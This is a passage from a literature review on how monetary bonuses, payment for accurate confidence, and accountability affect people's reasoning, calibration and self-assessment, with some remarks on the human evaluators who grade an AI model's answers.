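Experts generally overestimated how much the bonuses would improve performance. In a contest with $100 for the best set of predictions, 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students with training in experimental economics saw the unpaid results and predicted the paid ones. On average, they expected performance to improve by about 25% with the small bonus and by another 25% with the large one. On the Cognitive Reflection Test, the improvement from the small bonus to the large one was about that big. But over half of their predictions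 fell outside the margin of error around the actual result, and 90% of those were too high.

The students also rated their confidence at the end, on a scale from 0 to 7, and these ratings didn't affect their pay. The average was 6.2 for both the Cognitive Reflection Test, on which 39% of answers were right, and the card tasks. The ratings aren't probabilities, so they can't be used to measure overconfidence. But they barely changed with the size of the bonus, even on the test where accuracy rose by ten points. If the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed on that test, it was because the answers got better.

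Enke and colleagues offer two possible explanations for this. The students may have partly understood that the extra effort was not getting them much closer to the answer. Or they may have been so sure of their answers at normal pay that they saw little to improve.

### Why effort helped with the bat and the ball

A student who suspects that the ball does not cost 10 shillings can check by adding. If the ball cost 10, the bat would cost 110 and the two together 120. Every student in the experiment could add, so an extra minute of attention is enough to expose the mistake. Someone who answers 80% to the cancer question cannot check her answer unless she knows how to combine the base rate with the test result.

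Enke and colleagues found that, among students with the same bonus, spending an extra minute on a question was associated with only about one percentage point more accuracy. They conclude that solving these problems depends more on "the right way of looking at the problem" than on effort. This fits the idea that pay can increase effort but not skill. It also fits Camerer and Hogarth's observation that raising incentives alone had not eliminated violations of rationality in any replicated study.

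In *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) tested the role of knowledge more directly, with 1,706 participants. They first used simple questions to find out which rules people could apply. One asked whether Sally's car is more likely to have Bluetooth speakers, to be green, or to be green and have Bluetooth speakers. Anyone who ranks the combination last at least partly understands the rule that two things together cannot be more likely than either alone. At least a day later, participants faced harder problems that required the same rules but had a tempting wrong answer.

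People who knew the relevant rule were more likely to solve the harder problems, even after accounting for how reflective they were. Lawson and colleagues also told some people to think fast and others to think slowly. These groups differed about as much as people one point apart on a four-point reflection test. But the slow thinkers did only slightly better than people who worked at their own pace, so much of the difference seems to come from hurrying making people do worse. An employer may therefore gain more by not rushing people than by paying them to be careful.

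An earlier experiment by Borghans and colleagues fits this account. They paid people up to one euro per correct answer on ten puzzles, including the bat-and-ball problem. Pay raised scores except when people had only 30 seconds.

A bonus might similarly get an evaluator to look up a citation or run a piece of code, because she already knows how and can see from the result whether the model was right.

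### Reviews of pay and performance

Few other experiments have used stakes this large, but hundreds have compared some pay with none. Bonner and Sprinkle (2002), in *The effects of monetary incentives on effort and task performance*, draw on a 2000 review by Bonner and colleagues of 85 laboratory experiments. Incentives significantly improved performance in at most half of them. Counting significant results is crude, since a small study can easily miss a real effect, but the count gives little support to the idea that money reliably improves judgment.

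Condly, Clark and Stolovitch (2003) are much more positive in *The Effects of Incentives on Workplace Performance*. They searched about 600 studies, kept the 45 that met their standards, and found that incentives raised performance at work tasks by 22% on average, and by more when they went to a team. But the result depends a good deal on which studies are included. In an older review of field studies, Guzzo and colleagues (1985) found that the effects of financial incentives varied widely and had an average indistinguishable from zero.

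The type of work probably matters too. Bonner and Sprinkle distinguish between what people choose to work on, how long they work and how intensely. Pay can change all of these, and in many jobs, more hours or more concentration produces more output. A worker who earns a fixed amount for each toy she assembles will probably assemble more toys, though she may take less care over each one. Effort can also go into learning a better method, which tends to lower performance at first and raise it later. The Nairobi students had no chance to benefit from such learning because they had two paid questions and no feedback.

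Pay has also helped with some mental tasks. According to Enke and colleagues, when studies of school tests found a benefit, it was usually 0.10 to 0.15 standard deviations, compared with about 0.20 for the large bonus on the Cognitive Reflection Test. In one of those studies, by Levitt and colleagues, $20 raised pupils' scores if they received it immediately, but $10 had no effect, and neither did a reward promised for a month later. A bonus paid at the end of the quarter may likewise have little or no effect on an evaluator.

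Paying people for accuracy has had mixed results in anchoring experiments, and a 2010 study by Simmons and colleagues suggests why. Payment led people to adjust their estimates further from the anchor when they were sure which way to move, but made no difference when they were unsure.

### Paying people to know their own score

The experiments so far paid people for correct answers, but in *Why the unskilled are unaware*, Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues (2008) paid participants for correctly judging how well they had done. They wanted to test whether poor performers overrate themselves because they are unwilling to admit how badly they did. If so, money should make them more candid.

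In Study 3, the researchers recruited 46 people at a shooting competition who had an average of 34.5 years of experience with firearms. For $5, each answered ten multiple-choice questions on gun safety and stated their confidence in every answer, from 25% for a pure guess to 100%. The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, beforehand that they would earn another $10 if their average confidence came within 5% of their score.

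In Study 4, 57 undergraduates took a 20-question test of logical reasoning and then estimated how many answers they had got right. Just before estimating, students in the paid group learned they could earn $100 for the exact number or $30 for coming within 5%, and the experimenter showed them a small pile of hundred-dollar bills. Making the offer after the test is a strength of the study, because the money could no longer affect the answers. Any improvement in the estimates would have had to come from better or more honest self-assessment.

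People also estimated their percentile, meaning the share of others they had outscored. The table combines the paid and unpaid groups:

| Actual performance | Gun owners' estimate | Gun owners' true percentile | Students' estimate | Students' true percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | 64 | 11 | 59 | 14 |
| Middle half | 52 | 45 | 67 | 56 |
| Top quarter | 62 | 87 | 69 | 92 |

The gun owners' percentiles are questionable because some people seem to have confused percentiles with ranks. But their other answers were no better calibrated. Their confidence in individual answers exceeded their accuracy by 28 percentage points on average. The students overestimated their scores by 1.42 questions on average, and those in the bottom quarter by nearly four.

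The financial incentives had no significant overall effect on the gun owners' confidence, and the poorest performers were, if anything, more overconfident when they could earn money for accuracy. The students' estimates of their scores and percentiles did not become significantly more accurate either, in the bottom quarter or elsewhere. Nobody won the $100 prize, and only two students won the smaller one.

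Study 3 is too small to support much. Its bottom quarter contained eight people, roughly four in each group, so one unusually confident person could have produced the apparent harm. Study 4 is stronger, but it had only about 28 students in each group, and their errors varied so much that it had a good chance of detecting only a change of more than two questions in the average estimate. Money could have eliminated the average overestimate of 1.42 questions, and the study might well have missed it.

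Winning also took a lot of luck. Someone who knew she had a 60% chance on every question would get exactly six out of ten right only a quarter of the time, and exactly 12 out of 20 less than a fifth of the time. The $100 was therefore worth under $20 on average, even to a perfectly calibrated person. The low number of winners is weaker evidence of poor self-knowledge than it seems.

### Why poor performers overrate themselves

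Ehrlinger and colleagues were defending an explanation that two of them, Justin Kruger and David Dunning, had proposed in 1999. Writing a correct sentence requires the same knowledge of grammar as recognising an incorrect one. People who lack that knowledge make more mistakes and notice fewer of them. Because they choose the answers that seem most reasonable to them, they think they did well. In several studies, poor performers were worse than others at telling right answers from wrong ones, which means their confidence had poorer resolution.

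Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller argued in 2002 that much of the pattern could be statistical. Suppose that everyone has the same weak insight into their own standing, and that people in general think they are better than average. Their estimates might then follow a rule such as:

estimated percentile = 65 + 0.2 × (true percentile − 50)

Under the made-up rule, someone at the 14th percentile would guess 58, someone at the 56th would guess 66, and someone at the 92nd would guess 73. The students in Study 4 guessed 59, 67 and 69. The rule comes close without assuming that poor performers are especially bad at judging themselves. They make the largest errors because everyone's estimates cluster around 65, and their actual percentiles are furthest from it. This is regression to the mean combined with a general belief that one is better than average.

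Luck on the test adds to the effect. Some people land in the bottom quarter because they had a bad day, and their estimates may reflect what they usually achieve. Ehrlinger and colleagues tried to correct for this in a study of 124 students taking a psychology exam. They measured how reliable the ranks were by correlating results on that exam with results on a second one five weeks later, which gave 0.52. Dividing the slope of the line between true and estimated percentile by 0.52 gives roughly the slope expected without luck.

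The correction nearly doubled the slope, but the original slope was so shallow that this made little difference. Students in the bottom quarter had overestimated their percentile by 49 points, and the correction reduced that by only about five. On raw scores out of 40, their overestimate fell from 8.4 to 7.2 points, while the small underestimate by top students almost disappeared.

This is good evidence that unlucky test scores are not the main reason poor performers overrate themselves, but it does not rule out the rest of the statistical explanation. If everyone had equally weak insight and the same optimism, the worst students would misjudge their scores the most even on a perfectly reliable exam.

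People of all abilities tend to think they did well on tasks that feel easy and badly on tasks that feel hard. On the hard tasks in a 2006 study by Burson, Larrick and Klayman, poor performers' percentile estimates were quite accurate, while the best performers' were badly wrong. Ehrlinger and colleagues responded that poor performers also overestimated how many questions they got right, a judgment that doesn't require guessing how others did.

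A reanalysis of four studies compared two mistaken beliefs among poor performers, one about their own scores and one about the average score of the others. They had placed their test results at about the 58th percentile, when the results were actually at the 13th. The analysis suggests that they would have said the 28th if they had known their own scores, and that knowing the others' average would have made their estimates slightly worse. So the error was mostly about themselves, although both explanations allow for that.

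The failure of the $100 offer doesn't settle the dispute either. A prize would change nothing if poor performers lack the knowledge to spot their mistakes, or if everyone has the same weak insight and sincerely believes they are above average. The result is mainly evidence against the idea that poor performers privately know how badly they did and will admit it for money, and it is fairly weak evidence because the samples were so small. If the general optimism were partly boasting, money should have lowered everyone's estimates, but Study 4 could easily have missed a drop of that size.

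The two explanations suggest different remedies. On Kruger and Dunning's account, an evaluator who misjudges chemistry answers needs to learn more chemistry, which should improve both her verdicts and her self-assessment. On the statistical account, both strong and weak evaluators need to find out how they did. Kruger and Dunning tried a version of this in 1999 with some success. Top performers raised their estimates of their own standing after seeing how their peers had answered.

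## Experiments that pay for accurate confidence, item by item

In the experiments by Ehrlinger and colleagues, gun owners and students could earn money for the accuracy of a single estimate covering a whole test. Paying for accurate confidence in each answer gives people many more chances to win and lets researchers vary the stake between answers. Lebreton, Langdon and colleagues (2018) used this method in *Two sides of the same coin*, with a task that requires no knowledge.

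Participants saw two striped patches on a screen for 150 milliseconds and chose the one with the stronger contrast. After they chose, the screen showed the stake, which in the first experiment was a euro to win, a euro to lose or nothing. They then rated their confidence in their choice from 50% (a guess) to 100%. The researchers paid for these ratings using the matching-probability method, in which either the person's own choice or a lottery decides the outcome. An honest rating gave the best chance of winning the euro or, when a loss was at stake, of keeping it.

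Because the stake appeared after the choice, it could not make people look harder at the patches. Accuracy did not vary significantly with the stake in any of the four experiments, so better answers cannot explain the changes in confidence.

### The size of a stake and its sign

Most studies of incentives offer only rewards, so a larger stake is also a more pleasant prospect. Lebreton and colleagues separated the size of the stake from its pleasantness by using gains and losses of the same size, which let them compare three predictions. If people think more carefully when more is at stake, a possible loss should reduce overconfidence as much as a possible gain. If people believe what they would like to be true, both should raise confidence, because being right is welcome either way. If pleasant prospects make people feel surer, gains should raise confidence and losses should lower it.

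The results fit the third prediction:

| Experiment | People | Stakes, to win or lose | Effect on confidence | Effect on resolution (meta-d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | Nothing, €1 | Up 2.1 points per euro, from loss to gain | Up 0.34 with any stake |
| 2, pay for accurate confidence | 21 | Nothing, €1 | Up 2.5 points per euro | Up 0.40 with any stake |
| 2, pay for right choices | The same 21 | Nothing, €1 | Up 1.9 points per euro | No significant change |
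| 3 | 35 | €0.10, €1 | 4.0 points higher for gains than losses, plus 1.0 per euro | No significant change with size |
| 4 | 24 | €0.10, €1, €2 | Up 0.8 points per euro of gain, down 1.2 per euro of loss | No significant change with size |

All the effects on confidence in the table are statistically significant but small. Whether the stake was a gain or a loss mattered more than its size. In the third experiment, changing a possible loss of ten cents to a possible gain of ten cents raised confidence by about 4.2 points, and the same change with one euro raised it by about 6.1 points.

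In the first experiment, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 11 points when nothing was at stake. A possible gain raised this overconfidence by about three points, and a possible loss lowered it by about the same amount. The effect on overconfidence was less consistent than the effect on confidence, and in the second experiment the effect on overconfidence was not statistically significant. One likely reason is that overconfidence also reflects chance variation in accuracy.

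Confidence shifted by about the same amount whether the difference in contrast was obvious or barely visible. If people had reconsidered what they had seen, their confidence should have fallen most where the evidence was weak. Lebreton and colleagues could not tell whether the threat of a loss made people judge themselves more accurately or just lowered their confidence, which would also improve calibration in overconfident people. The uniform shift favours the second explanation. If it is right, the threat of a loss would worsen calibration in underconfident people.

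Participants had little chance of noticing the bias from their earnings. The expected reduction in the chance of success grows with the square of the rating error, so an extra three points of confidence would lower a well-calibrated person's chance by only about 0.1 percentage points. For someone already 11 points overconfident, the same increase would lower it by a further 0.75 points, bringing the total reduction to about two points.

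### Whether payment improves resolution

The same experiments offer some of the best evidence that paying for accurate confidence can improve resolution. In the first experiment, meta-d′ was 0.34 higher when people could gain or lose a euro than when no money was at stake, and gains and losses had the same effect. By comparison, meta-d′ would be about 1.05 for an unbiased person who got 70% of such choices right and whose confidence made full use of what they saw. As the evidence got stronger, confidence rose when people were right and fell when they were wrong, and both changes were steeper with money at stake.

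In the second experiment, the improvement appeared only when the researchers paid for accurate confidence ratings. When the euro depended on the choice alone, careful ratings earned participants nothing, and meta-d′ barely changed. Gains raised confidence and losses lowered it under both forms of payment.

Experiments 3 and 4 had no unpaid trials, so they could test only whether larger stakes worked better than smaller ones, and there was no sign that they did. Having something at stake may matter more than how much is at stake, although Lebreton and colleagues also mention that they had fewer ratings at each stake and that people may choke under pressure.

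The comparison with unpaid trials also has a weakness. The same people completed paid and unpaid trials in one session, so they may have saved their effort for the paid ratings. Part of the apparent improvement could then come from participants rating their confidence less carefully than usual on the unpaid trials. An employer who compared a paid group of evaluators with a separate unpaid group might see a smaller difference.

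Later work contradicts the gain in resolution less than its reputation suggests. Hoven, Brunner and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational signals disrupt metacognitive signals in the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, scanned the brains of 32 people as they did a version of the task. Confidence rose by 0.8 points at each step from a possible loss to nothing at stake to a possible gain, and resolution did not change significantly. But participants won or lost points based on whether their choices were right, not whether their confidence was accurate, and Lebreton and colleagues had also found no gain in resolution under those conditions.

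Bröder and colleagues cite a different study as the failed replication, and it has the same limitation. *Metacognition and the effect of incentive motivation in two compulsive disorders* (Hoven, de Boer and colleagues, 2021), first released as a preprint, included 27 people with gambling disorder, 28 with obsessive-compulsive disorder and 55 others. The stakes again depended on correct choices, so the study does not test whether paying for accurate confidence improves resolution. It does replicate the bias well, since confidence was 3.1 points higher with a gain at stake than with a loss, though 25 of its participants came from the group's earlier work.

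An earlier comparison of payment rules by Hollard, Massoni and Vergnaud also provides some evidence of improvement. It found that incentives helped people's confidence separate right answers from wrong ones, at least when they stood to gain.

### One's own choices and other people's

Gains and losses affect confidence in learning tasks as well as in judgments of striped patches. Lebreton, Bacily and colleagues (2019), in *Contextual influence on confidence judgments in human reinforcement learning*, had people learn by trial and error which options paid off. People were surer of their choices when seeking gains than when avoiding losses, although they did equally well in both cases. A second experiment paid participants for accurate confidence, so inflated reports would cost them money.

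Salem-Garcia, Massoni and colleagues (2024) tested whether the bias affects all judgments of probability or mainly people's judgments about themselves. In *Monetary incentives bias confidence judgements less in the absence of choice*, they showed 200 people clouds of moving dots. Half decided which way the dots were moving, and the other half watched a computer decide. Both groups then estimated the probability that the decision was right, with either £1 to win, £1 to lose or no money at stake on the accuracy of their estimate. They all knew that about 75% of decisions were right.

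Gains and losses led to different estimates in both groups, but the difference was smaller among the people who had only watched. *Deciphering the effects of incentive motivation on probabilistic judgments*, a preprint covering four experiments, also found a substantially larger bias in people's confidence in their own decisions than in their beliefs about hypotheses from elsewhere. Salem-Garcia and colleagues suggest that the prospect of a gain draws people's attention to evidence for the chosen option, and more strongly when they made the choice themselves.

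An evaluator who estimates the chance that a model's answer is right is in much the same position as the people who watched the computer. But if she first gives a verdict and then says how sure she is of it, she is judging her own choice, so the bias may be larger. Nobody in these experiments judged written answers, however.

### Paying people to predict what they will remember

Bröder and colleagues studied people's predictions of their own recall rather than their confidence in answers already given. In the first experiment, 128 people, mostly students at the University of Mannheim, saw 60 German nouns for three seconds each. After each word, they typed their estimated chance of recalling it later. They then spent three minutes on puzzles, followed by five minutes writing down every word they could remember.

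Everyone earned money for recall, and half could also win or lose up to five cents on each prediction. Those who could tried out the payments with a slider and had to answer questions about them correctly before starting. The researchers repeated the experiment with 129 people and words printed in four sizes, because people expect to remember large words better than they do.

| | Experiment 1, unpaid predictions | Experiment 1, paid | Experiment 2, unpaid predictions | Experiment 2, paid |
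|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted recall | 38% | 50% | 44% | 53% |
| Average overconfidence | 0.5 points | 14 points | 1 point | 9 points |
| Resolution (gamma) | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

Recall did not differ significantly between people who were paid for their predictions and people who were not in either experiment. The unpaid group was almost perfectly calibrated on average, while the paid group was clearly overconfident. Payment significantly improved resolution in the first experiment but not in the second. Even in the first, overconfidence increased nearly twice as much as resolution did, relative to how much people varied on each measure.

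Print size was a good test of why people rely on misleading cues. Large print raised predictions by about as much in the paid group as in the unpaid one, and it had no significant effect on recall. If participants had raised their predictions because they thought the researchers expected it, or to save themselves the trouble of looking for a better cue, payment should have reduced the effect. People seem to have sincerely expected to remember the large words better.

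### Whether the payment rule explains the rise

Bröder and colleagues used a linear scoring rule to pay for predictions. They chose it because proper scoring rules are hard to explain and some earlier comparisons had found similar results with both kinds of rule. A linear rule is not proper because it rewards people for rounding every prediction to 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. This could distort the averages, though not obviously upwards.

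If someone believes she has a 38% chance of recalling each word, her most profitable prediction under the linear rule is 0% for every word, so her average falls from 38% to zero. Extreme reporting could raise an average from 38% to 50% only if beliefs were lopsided. For example, she might believe she has a 55% chance of recalling each word in one half of the list and a 21% chance for each word in the other half. Her beliefs would average 38%, but her most profitable predictions would be 100% and 0%, which average 50%. Such beliefs are possible, but there is little reason to expect them in both experiments. Most of Healy and Kagel's participants also reported honestly under a linear rule, although they had not received the same lesson on how extreme reports can raise earnings.

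Loss aversion more plausibly explains how the rule could have caused the rise. A prediction of 50% wins and loses nothing. Suppose someone gives a word a 40% chance and feels a loss twice as strongly as an equal gain. If she predicts 0%, she has a 60% chance of winning five cents and a 40% chance of losing five, which feels to her like losing ten. On average, that feels like losing one cent, so she would rather say 50%. The same is true of any belief between one third and two thirds.

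The unpaid averages were 38% and 44%, so hedging toward 50% would have raised predictions and created overconfidence without making anyone more optimistic. The paid averages were 50% and 53%, close to what hedging would produce. Hedging alone can't explain an average of 53%, but the difference from 50% is small enough to be chance.

Repeating the experiment with a list that people could mostly recall would help separate the two explanations. Optimism should still raise predictions, while hedging should now lower them towards 50%. Bröder and colleagues have published their raw data, which could also show whether paid participants gave 50% as their prediction more often. For now, these experiments are good evidence that this payment scheme damaged calibration, but weaker evidence that rewards make people feel more confident.

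Hedging cannot explain the results of Lebreton and colleagues in the same way. Their participants rated their confidence between 50% and 100%, so hedging toward 50% would have lowered their ratings. Lebreton and colleagues also used a proper rule, and in one version of the experiment they did not pay for the ratings.

### Mood and momentary feelings

The most popular explanation for why rewards might make people surer is that they improve mood. Bröder and colleagues describe a study by Meloy, Russo and Miller (2006) that asked people for ranges they were 90% sure contained a quantity's true value. When the researchers paid for accuracy, people gave narrower ranges, and far fewer of these contained the true value. Payment also improved people's moods, and this change statistically accounted for the rise in overconfidence. Other studies have linked joy to more overconfidence and worry to less.

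This kind of analysis shows that mood and overconfidence moved together when people were paid. It is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes mood directly, because the payment may have affected each one separately.

Ordinary mood also fits poorly with the experiments on striped patches, because the stakes there switched between gains and losses within seconds and confidence switched with them. Lebreton and colleagues propose a faster version of the same idea, in which people treat their momentary feeling about a possible gain or loss as information about how sure they are. This explains the direction of the effect, but not why it was smaller among people who watched the computer choose, since they saw the same stakes and presumably had similar feelings about them. Extra attention to evidence for one's own choice may be needed to explain the difference.

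Brain imaging has not settled the matter. Hoven, Brunner and colleagues expected to find that stakes and confidence both affected activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that responds to value. After participants had seen the stake, activity there rose with confidence when they could win, but the researchers found no such relationship when participants could lose or had nothing at stake. None of their models had predicted that the relationship would be absent when people could lose.

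Another possible explanation is that people enjoy betting on themselves. Benoît and colleagues found that this enjoyment inflated reported confidence under the matching-probability method, which Lebreton and colleagues also used. But when Lebreton and colleagues removed the lottery and paid only for correct choices, gains and losses still shifted confidence by 1.9 points per euro, compared with 2.5 with the lottery. Enjoyment of betting on oneself can therefore explain only a small part of the shift, if any.

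### Paying for confidence intervals

Paying people for good ranges is harder than paying for single probabilities. If a bonus goes to anyone whose 90% ranges contain the truth nine times in ten, an evaluator could give nine absurdly wide ranges and one absurdly narrow one and look perfectly calibrated. Dargnies and Hollard (2009), in *Incentives to learn calibration*, avoided this problem by using payment in a training stage and then measuring calibration on a separate task.

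In Paris, 53 people trained for half an hour by answering 20 questions with ranges. They started with 20 euros and could lose up to one euro on each question. They lost the full euro if their range missed the answer, and otherwise an amount proportional to the range's width. After each question, they saw everyone's ranges, earnings and positions in the contest. They and 34 untrained people then gave 10%, 50% and 90% ranges for ten new questions.

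| Ranges | Ideal number containing the answer, out of 10 | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 5 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| 10% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Training seems to have made people give slightly wider ranges at every level. This helped at 50% and 90%, where the ranges were too narrow, but hurt at 10%, where they were already too wide. The differences in the table are not statistically significant. The researchers found an improvement in some of their other analyses, mainly among men, but the evidence for the men's 90% ranges was weak (p = 0.089).

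The training payments did not specifically reward 90% ranges. Someone who knew only the outer limits that the researchers supplied would have kept the most money on average by giving a range that covered half the distance between those limits. That range would contain the answer only half the time. Participants had a reason to learn that narrow ranges are risky, but not to learn how wide a 90% range should be. They also received money, feedback and competition together, so we cannot tell from the study which of these had an effect.

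The untrained group expected 8.0 of their 90% ranges to contain the answer, but only 4.8 did. They knew their ranges were imperfect but underestimated how often they missed.

### Other studies in which pay raised overconfidence

Bröder and colleagues list several more cases. In a 2011 study by Roch, McNall and Caputo, people rated teachers on video and then judged how accurate their own ratings were. Incentives raised their confidence but improved their accuracy less or not at all. This task is the closest of all these to an evaluator's work. Krawczyk (2012) found that paying people to judge their standing correctly made them more likely to claim to be better than average.

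Yates, Lee and Bush (1997) had students answer trivia questions and compared their stated probabilities with those implied by the lowest price at which they would sell a bet on their answer. American students appeared more overconfident when they had to name a price. Taiwanese students, who were more overconfident to begin with, did not change. The method may have inflated the American result, because people often ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it, and a high asking price would look like high confidence.

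In *Overconfidence is universal?*, Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues (2018) tested a broader range of people: 319 students in Japan, Hong Kong and Canada, with the Canadians divided into those of European and East Asian descent. Students took a maths test and a test of recognising emotions from photographs of eyes. Before and after each test, they spread ten coins or tokens across the deciles of the class ranking. Those with coins kept the ones they had placed on the decile where they finished.

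Real money significantly increased overestimation of rank only among the Japanese students, by 11.4 percentile points. Among the others, the change ranged from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 3.8, with margins of error of seven to ten points. But the paid Japanese students' estimates of their rank were only 3.7 points higher than the unpaid students', a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rest of the 11.4 points arose because the paid students ranked lower. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that money makes people think more highly of themselves.

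Students also spread real coins more widely than tokens, most clearly in Hong Kong. This could be another case of hedging rather than a sign that money made them less certain. If a student thinks she has a 30% chance of finishing in one tenth and a 25% chance of finishing in the next, putting ten one-dollar coins on the first earns her $3.00 on average, and putting five on each earns $2.75. She may still prefer the even split because it gives her a better chance of winning something. The money did not improve the predictions. Students placed both coins and tokens correctly about as often as they would have by chance.

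### Studies in which paid predictions were lower or better calibrated

Bröder and colleagues also discuss contrary results. Koriat and colleagues (2004) found lower predictions of recall in an experiment that paid for accuracy than in a similar one that did not. They had not randomly assigned people to the two experiments, so other differences may be responsible. Payment also failed to correct the error they were studying, which was that people predicted about the same recall after a week as after ten minutes, although they remembered much less after a week.

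Hasselhorn, Hager and Möller (1987) asked 80 people to predict how many words they would recall from each of 12 lists, and promised half of them extra money if they were among the six most accurate. People generally expected to do worse than they did, by 22% in the unpaid group and 15% in the paid group. The smaller gap counts as better calibration, but a general increase in confidence would also have produced it, because these participants started out underconfident. They could also have narrowed the gap by writing down fewer words.

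The clearest improvements come from real exams. Callender, Franco-Watkins and Roberts (2016) and Sabater-Grande, Georgantzís and Herranz-Zarzoso (2023) rewarded students for accurate estimates of their exam marks. Overconfidence fell in both studies because the students' marks rose, not because they lowered their estimates. A student who expects 80% and usually gets 70% can earn such a reward by studying more, if she learns of it early enough. Callender and colleagues also studied instruction, training and feedback, which may have contributed to the better marks.

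Higher marks are a benefit, arguably a more valuable one than lower estimates would have been. But the students had a syllabus and time to study, which participants in a one-hour experiment do not. Two other classroom studies, by Hacker, Bol and Bahbahani (2008) and by Miller and Geraci (2011), offered course credit for accurate predictions of exam results and found no significant effect on calibration.

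## Experiments on accountability

An employer can also make the evaluator accountable, which means she expects to have to justify her judgment to someone. This can take as little as a short meeting. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* covers 266 experiments from articles published between 1970 and 2016. The most common effect was that accountable people took longer to decide. That is only a weak reason to expect better judgment, since the students in Nairobi also took longer when a month's income was at stake and mostly did no better.

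Accountability covers too many arrangements for an average effect to mean much. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, define it by who must answer to whom, for what, under which rules and with what consequences. In experiments, the results have depended a good deal on whether people know the audience's opinion and whether they learn about the audience before or after judging. It also matters whether the audience holds people accountable for how they reached a judgment (process accountability) or for whether it was right (outcome accountability).

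### How an audience changes people's thinking

The psychologist Philip Tetlock developed the best-known theory of these effects in the 1980s and 1990s. Sluga explains in *Hour of Judgment* that the theory mainly assumes people want approval and want to think no harder than they have to.

An evaluator who knows that her manager admires the model can please the manager by agreeing. In one of Tetlock's early experiments, people who had to justify their positions on controversial issues moved towards the audience's view when they knew what it was. Managers tend to rate employees too highly when they must defend the ratings to those employees. *Do the Right Thing* studied the staff of several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. It found that accountability sometimes led them to emphasise what their own constituency would accept rather than the most accurate information.

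An employee who doesn't know her manager's opinion can't simply agree with it. Her best way to avoid embarrassment is to think of the objections the manager might raise and check whether her judgment holds up against them. Tetlock called this pre-emptive self-criticism. In an early experiment, people who did not know the audience's views wrote down more complex private thoughts about the issues.

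If someone has already marked an answer correct when the manager asks her for an explanation, the easiest way to protect her reputation is to find reasons why it was correct. Psychologists call this defensive bolstering, and it could leave her more confident in a wrong judgment than she was before the manager asked.

The timing of accountability can matter even before people commit to a judgment. In a 1983 experiment using a legal case, Tetlock studied the primacy effect, the tendency to give too much weight to the evidence one sees first. The effect disappeared when people learned before reading the evidence that they would have to justify their judgment, but not when they learned this afterwards.

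*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) combines such results into a set of conditions. People are most likely to think self-critically if they learn, before forming any opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be reasonably well informed, have a legitimate reason for asking, and care about accuracy and how people reached their judgment rather than about a particular conclusion. These extra conditions make sense under the same theory. An audience that wants to be amused gives people no reason to be accurate, and one that knows little about the subject may accept any plausible story. People who think the questions are none of the audience's business may put their effort into deflecting them.

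A researcher in the field told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment, and that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms" make people more self-critical. He added that people need to respect the audience they answer to.

More careful thought can also do harm. Tetlock and Boettger found in 1989 that accountability made people more easily distracted by information of little diagnostic value. People who expect questions about all the information they were given may feel obliged to use all of it. For example, an evaluator preparing to defend her verdict on a proof might start giving weight to its layout and number of references.

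### Effects on confidence

Few accountability experiments have measured whether people's confidence matched their accuracy. One that did, Tetlock and Kim's *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (1987), showed participants how real people had answered 16 items on a personality test. Participants then predicted how the same people had answered 16 more. Some participants learned that their responses would be anonymous. Others learned, either before or after seeing the first 16 answers, that they would have to justify their responses.

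Participants who knew from the start that they would have to justify themselves formed more complex impressions, made more accurate predictions and stated more appropriate confidence. Those who learned this only after seeing the answers did not show these benefits.

Including a late warning makes the experiment more informative than a simple comparison with anonymity, because accountable people might state less confidence than they feel to avoid looking foolish. Participants warned late had the same reason to understate their confidence when they made their predictions, but their confidence was less appropriate than that of participants warned early. The early warning therefore seems to have changed how people read the evidence. Some of the improvement in calibration may still have come from the better predictions, as it did when students raised their exam marks.

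Cautious reporting is harder to rule out in another 1987 experiment, by Arkes, Christensen, Lai and Blumer. As Ehrlinger and colleagues describe it, students were less overconfident about their answers to a general knowledge quiz when they expected to discuss them with a group of peers. They may have thought harder about what they knew. They may also have wanted to keep classmates from seeing "100%" beside a wrong answer. Either explanation might satisfy an employer who only needs usable numbers, but if the second is right, the effect could vanish once the group stopped meeting. Arkes and colleagues also reduced overconfidence without an audience, by giving people feedback on a few especially tough questions at the start.

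Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) compared process and outcome accountability by asking people for probability judgments about other people's attitudes. Those who had to justify how they made their judgments gave more accurate probabilities than those who were held accountable for the outcome. Tetlock and Mellers count this study, along with Tetlock and Kim's, as evidence that accountability can improve calibration.

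Why process accountability worked better is less clear. The two groups did not differ in how much information they gathered, so the advantage presumably came from how they used it. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates suggested that process accountability gives people some guidance, whereas outcome accountability is like shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter. They also suggested that people find it stressful to answer for results they can't fully control. According to Sluga, nobody tested the stress explanation for about twenty years, until Häusser and colleagues found similar levels of stress under both kinds of accountability.

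### When accountability raised confidence

The least encouraging result comes from Ehrlinger and colleagues, who had found no clear improvement in self-assessment from cash prizes. Their Study 5 had 42 undergraduates answer ten multiple-choice questions from a guide to the law school admission test. The researchers told a randomly chosen group beforehand that the supervising professor would interview them for five to ten minutes about the reasons for their answers. These students also had to consent to an audio recording. After the test, everyone estimated how many answers they had got right and their percentile.

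Across both groups, students overestimated their percentile by 20 points on average. They did not overestimate their number of right answers overall, although those in the bottom quarter did.

Students who expected the interview gave higher estimates of their score, after adjusting for their actual scores, although Ehrlinger and colleagues had predicted little or no difference. Their percentile estimates were also higher, but that difference fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The interview raised percentile estimates most among the weakest students, who were already the most overconfident.

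The design was close to the kind of accountability that Lerner and Tetlock recommend. The students knew about the interview before they started, the professor was well informed and had an obvious reason to ask, and the questions concerned their reasoning. Confidence may have risen because the students prepared for the interview by thinking of reasons for the answers they had chosen. A student who has rehearsed three arguments for option B will probably feel surer of it, even if the correct answer is D.

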